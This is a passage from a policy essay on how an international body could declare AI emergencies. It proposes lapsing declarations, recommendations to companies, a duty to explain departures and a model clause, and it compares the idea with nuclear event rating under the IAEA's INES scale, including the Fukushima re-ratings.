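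The early evidence about an AI incident may be poor enough to make a 40% chance of error realistic, so any declaration the director makes alone should be brief. If it lapsed after 72 hours unless the committee had met and the director had confirmed it, a mistaken declaration would end soon without anyone having to admit the mistake.

Confirmed declarations should expire as well, unlike the WHO's. An AI declaration could last 30 days and be renewed only on fresh advice, for up to six months in total. After that, governments could either vote to extend it or move the problem to a permanent programme. People may mistake automatic expiry for an all-clear, so the director should have to explain what danger remains.

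### Advice to companies, and a duty to answer it

Under the IHR, recommendations go to states. Heath suspects that governments insisted on this after the WHO advised the public directly during SARS. The same rule would work badly for AI, because a developer can change or withdraw its model within hours, while a government may first need to find a law that lets it intervene. Chesterman and Hall call AI governance primarily "a public-private problem". An AI body should be able to address companies and their governments at the same time.

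A company that the body named would need a way to object. *International AI Institutions* describes a proposal by the scholar Gutierrez for alerts about dangerous AI systems, modelled on the "red notices" that Interpol sends to police forces about wanted people. Developers could contest an alert before an arbitration board. The alert would have to stay in force in the meantime, or companies would appeal just to gain time.

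Anyone who departed from the advice should have to explain why. The IHR require this mainly of governments that go further than the advice. In an AI emergency the greater worry might be a government or company that did too little, so the duty should cover that too. The duty would not force anyone to follow the advice, but it would make unconvincing explanations public. Governments often failed to report their travel measures in 2020, and companies might also be slow to explain themselves if they thought an explanation would be used against them. Zhang and colleagues describe a helpful principle in the European Union's code of practice for AI, under which reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

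### A model clause

The following clause is only an illustration of how these choices could fit together. It does not come from any government or published proposal.

1. The Director may declare an AI emergency if AI is a known or credibly suspected cause of an event that is new or markedly worse than before, that poses a risk of serious harm to people or essential services in several states, and that requires a coordinated international response.
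2. The Director shall first consult the affected states, the developer's home state and the Expert Committee. No state may veto a declaration. If delay would be dangerous, the Director may declare first, but the declaration lapses after 72 hours unless the Committee meets and the Director confirms it.
3. Nobody with a current financial interest in an AI company may serve on the Committee. The Director shall publish how many members supported and opposed a declaration, with their reasons but not their names.
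4. The Director may issue non-binding recommendations to states and companies. Any that do substantially more or less than the Director recommends shall explain why within seven days. An explanation is not an admission of fault.
5. The Director may withhold technical details that would help an attacker, but shall give them in confidence to those who need them to protect others.
6. A declaration expires after 30 days. The Director may renew it on fresh advice for up to six months in total, after which only the member states may extend it.

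A General Assembly resolution could establish most of this clause, but the duty to explain would not bind states unless they accepted it in a treaty or wrote it into their own laws.

### Objections

The United States and China might refuse to take part. Chesterman and Hall do not want either to be able to hold up the process, and suggest that countries such as Britain, France, Singapore, India and Japan begin without them. Those countries could create a body, but it would know little about the most advanced models unless a developer's home government let it cooperate. The best hope of persuading the United States and China is self-interest, since each would want to hear quickly about a dangerous failure in the other's laboratories. Heath also cites scholars who think powerful states often like expert bodies, because their scientific resources give them more influence there than in an assembly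 where every country has one vote.

Secrecy is a harder problem. Gomez and colleagues found that for most kinds of AI incident, developers are almost the only people who can see the danger before it causes harm, and they have the least incentive to report it. The researchers therefore argue for mandatory reporting. A body that could not require reports could still use other sources, as the WHO does when it follows up rumours of an outbreak. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered one of the ten incidents, a Russian influence campaign that developers' data alone would not have revealed. Companies could also let outside specialists review sensitive results in confidence. None of this would help if a government classified the evidence, because the director could then report only that the government had issued a warning the committee could not check.

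Investors would probably react to a declaration, especially one that named a company. Markets have had mixed reactions to PHEIC declarations, but this offers limited reassurance because those declarations concerned viruses, not the products of listed companies. The body could reduce the damage by naming the danger instead of the developer where this was enough to protect people, by making announcements outside trading hours when it was safe to wait, and by forbidding members and staff to trade on what they knew. It should not promise to keep markets calm. When a share price falls because a product is dangerous, investors are responding to real information, and they would hear rumours of a serious incident even without a declaration.

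*International AI Institutions* raises the objection that an international response might come too late once a dangerous system is in use. This is correct for an event that does all its damage in an afternoon, when only companies and national authorities with plans already in place could help. But the three events of 2026 took between days and months to unfold. A declaration is most useful to those the harm has not yet reached, who may still have time to install an update or disconnect a system.

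Finally, an alarm could help attackers, a problem officials already faced with the cryptography warnings. Paragraph 5 of the model clause therefore separates the public warning from the technical details, which are shared confidentially. But sharing the details with more people makes a leak more likely, and sharing them with too few means that some who need to fix their systems will not know how. In some cases the director should wait until a repair is ready, provided there is no sign that anyone is already exploiting the weakness.

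### The nuclear alternative

Governments that do not want to give anyone the power to declare an AI emergency could copy a system from nuclear safety. The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale in 1990. Countries use it voluntarily to rate events on their own territory from 1 to 7, and each level is about ten times as severe as the one below. According to the IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, countries consider the effects on people and the environment, damage to a facility's barriers and controls, and failures of safety measures even when nobody was harmed. Almost 80 countries have appointed an official to manage the ratings.

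Self-rating requires much less of states than a declaration by an outsider does. The country where an event happens usually has the best information, and it cannot be insulted by its own rating. The scale also gives officials a routine way to publicise near misses, which the WHO's procedure does not. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has committed to send ratings for certain events to the IAEA, though according to the NRC's *Event Scale*, the commission does not require the companies it licenses to use the scale.

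But the IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014) explains that countries rate events retrospectively and should not use a rating to decide on an emergency response, so the scale does not work as an alarm. It also strongly recommends that other countries refrain from "second guessing" the country where an accident happened. A government that played down an accident would therefore face little official contradiction.

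The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which began on 11 March 2011, showed how slowly a rating can come to reflect an accident's severity. Japanese regulators first rated it at level 4, and by 18 March had raised most of the affected reactors to level 5, according to Albright and Walrond's *Characterizing the Crisis at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station*. On 12 April they provisionally raised the accident to level 7 (Dalton (2011), *Fukushima-Daiichi INES Rating Increased To Level 7*). *Japan raises nuclear crisis level to 7* (Physics Today, 2011) reported that they did so because of new data on how much radiation had escaped, not because of a change at the plant.

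The plant had lost the power for its instruments, so the delay is not evidence of concealment. The IAEA later concluded that in the first days anyone could have known only that the accident was between levels 3 and 7. It now advises countries to issue a provisional rating or announce that an event is "at least" a certain level. An AI body could use the "at least" wording in its alerts, since it too would often know the minimum damage long before the maximum.

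AI incidents would be harder to rate because they have no equivalent of the amount of radioactive material released, which alone determines the top two levels of the nuclear scale. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) collects broader objections to copying nuclear institutions. AI develops faster than institutions can respond, private companies play a much larger part, and countries do not share a view of the danger as they did after the bombing of Hiroshima. These objections are stronger against a new agency than against a voluntary scale, but a country might still struggle to rate an incident inside a company that would not share its records.

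The nuclear system relies on a separate 1986 convention for early notification of accidents, rather than on the scale. An AI body could also use both ratings and warnings, with host countries rating incidents afterwards and a director declaring emergencies while there was still time to act. The ratings would gradually give the director the comparable counts needed to recognise an abnormal rise. If governments accepted only the scale, other countries would have to rely on the host's judgement during an emergency.
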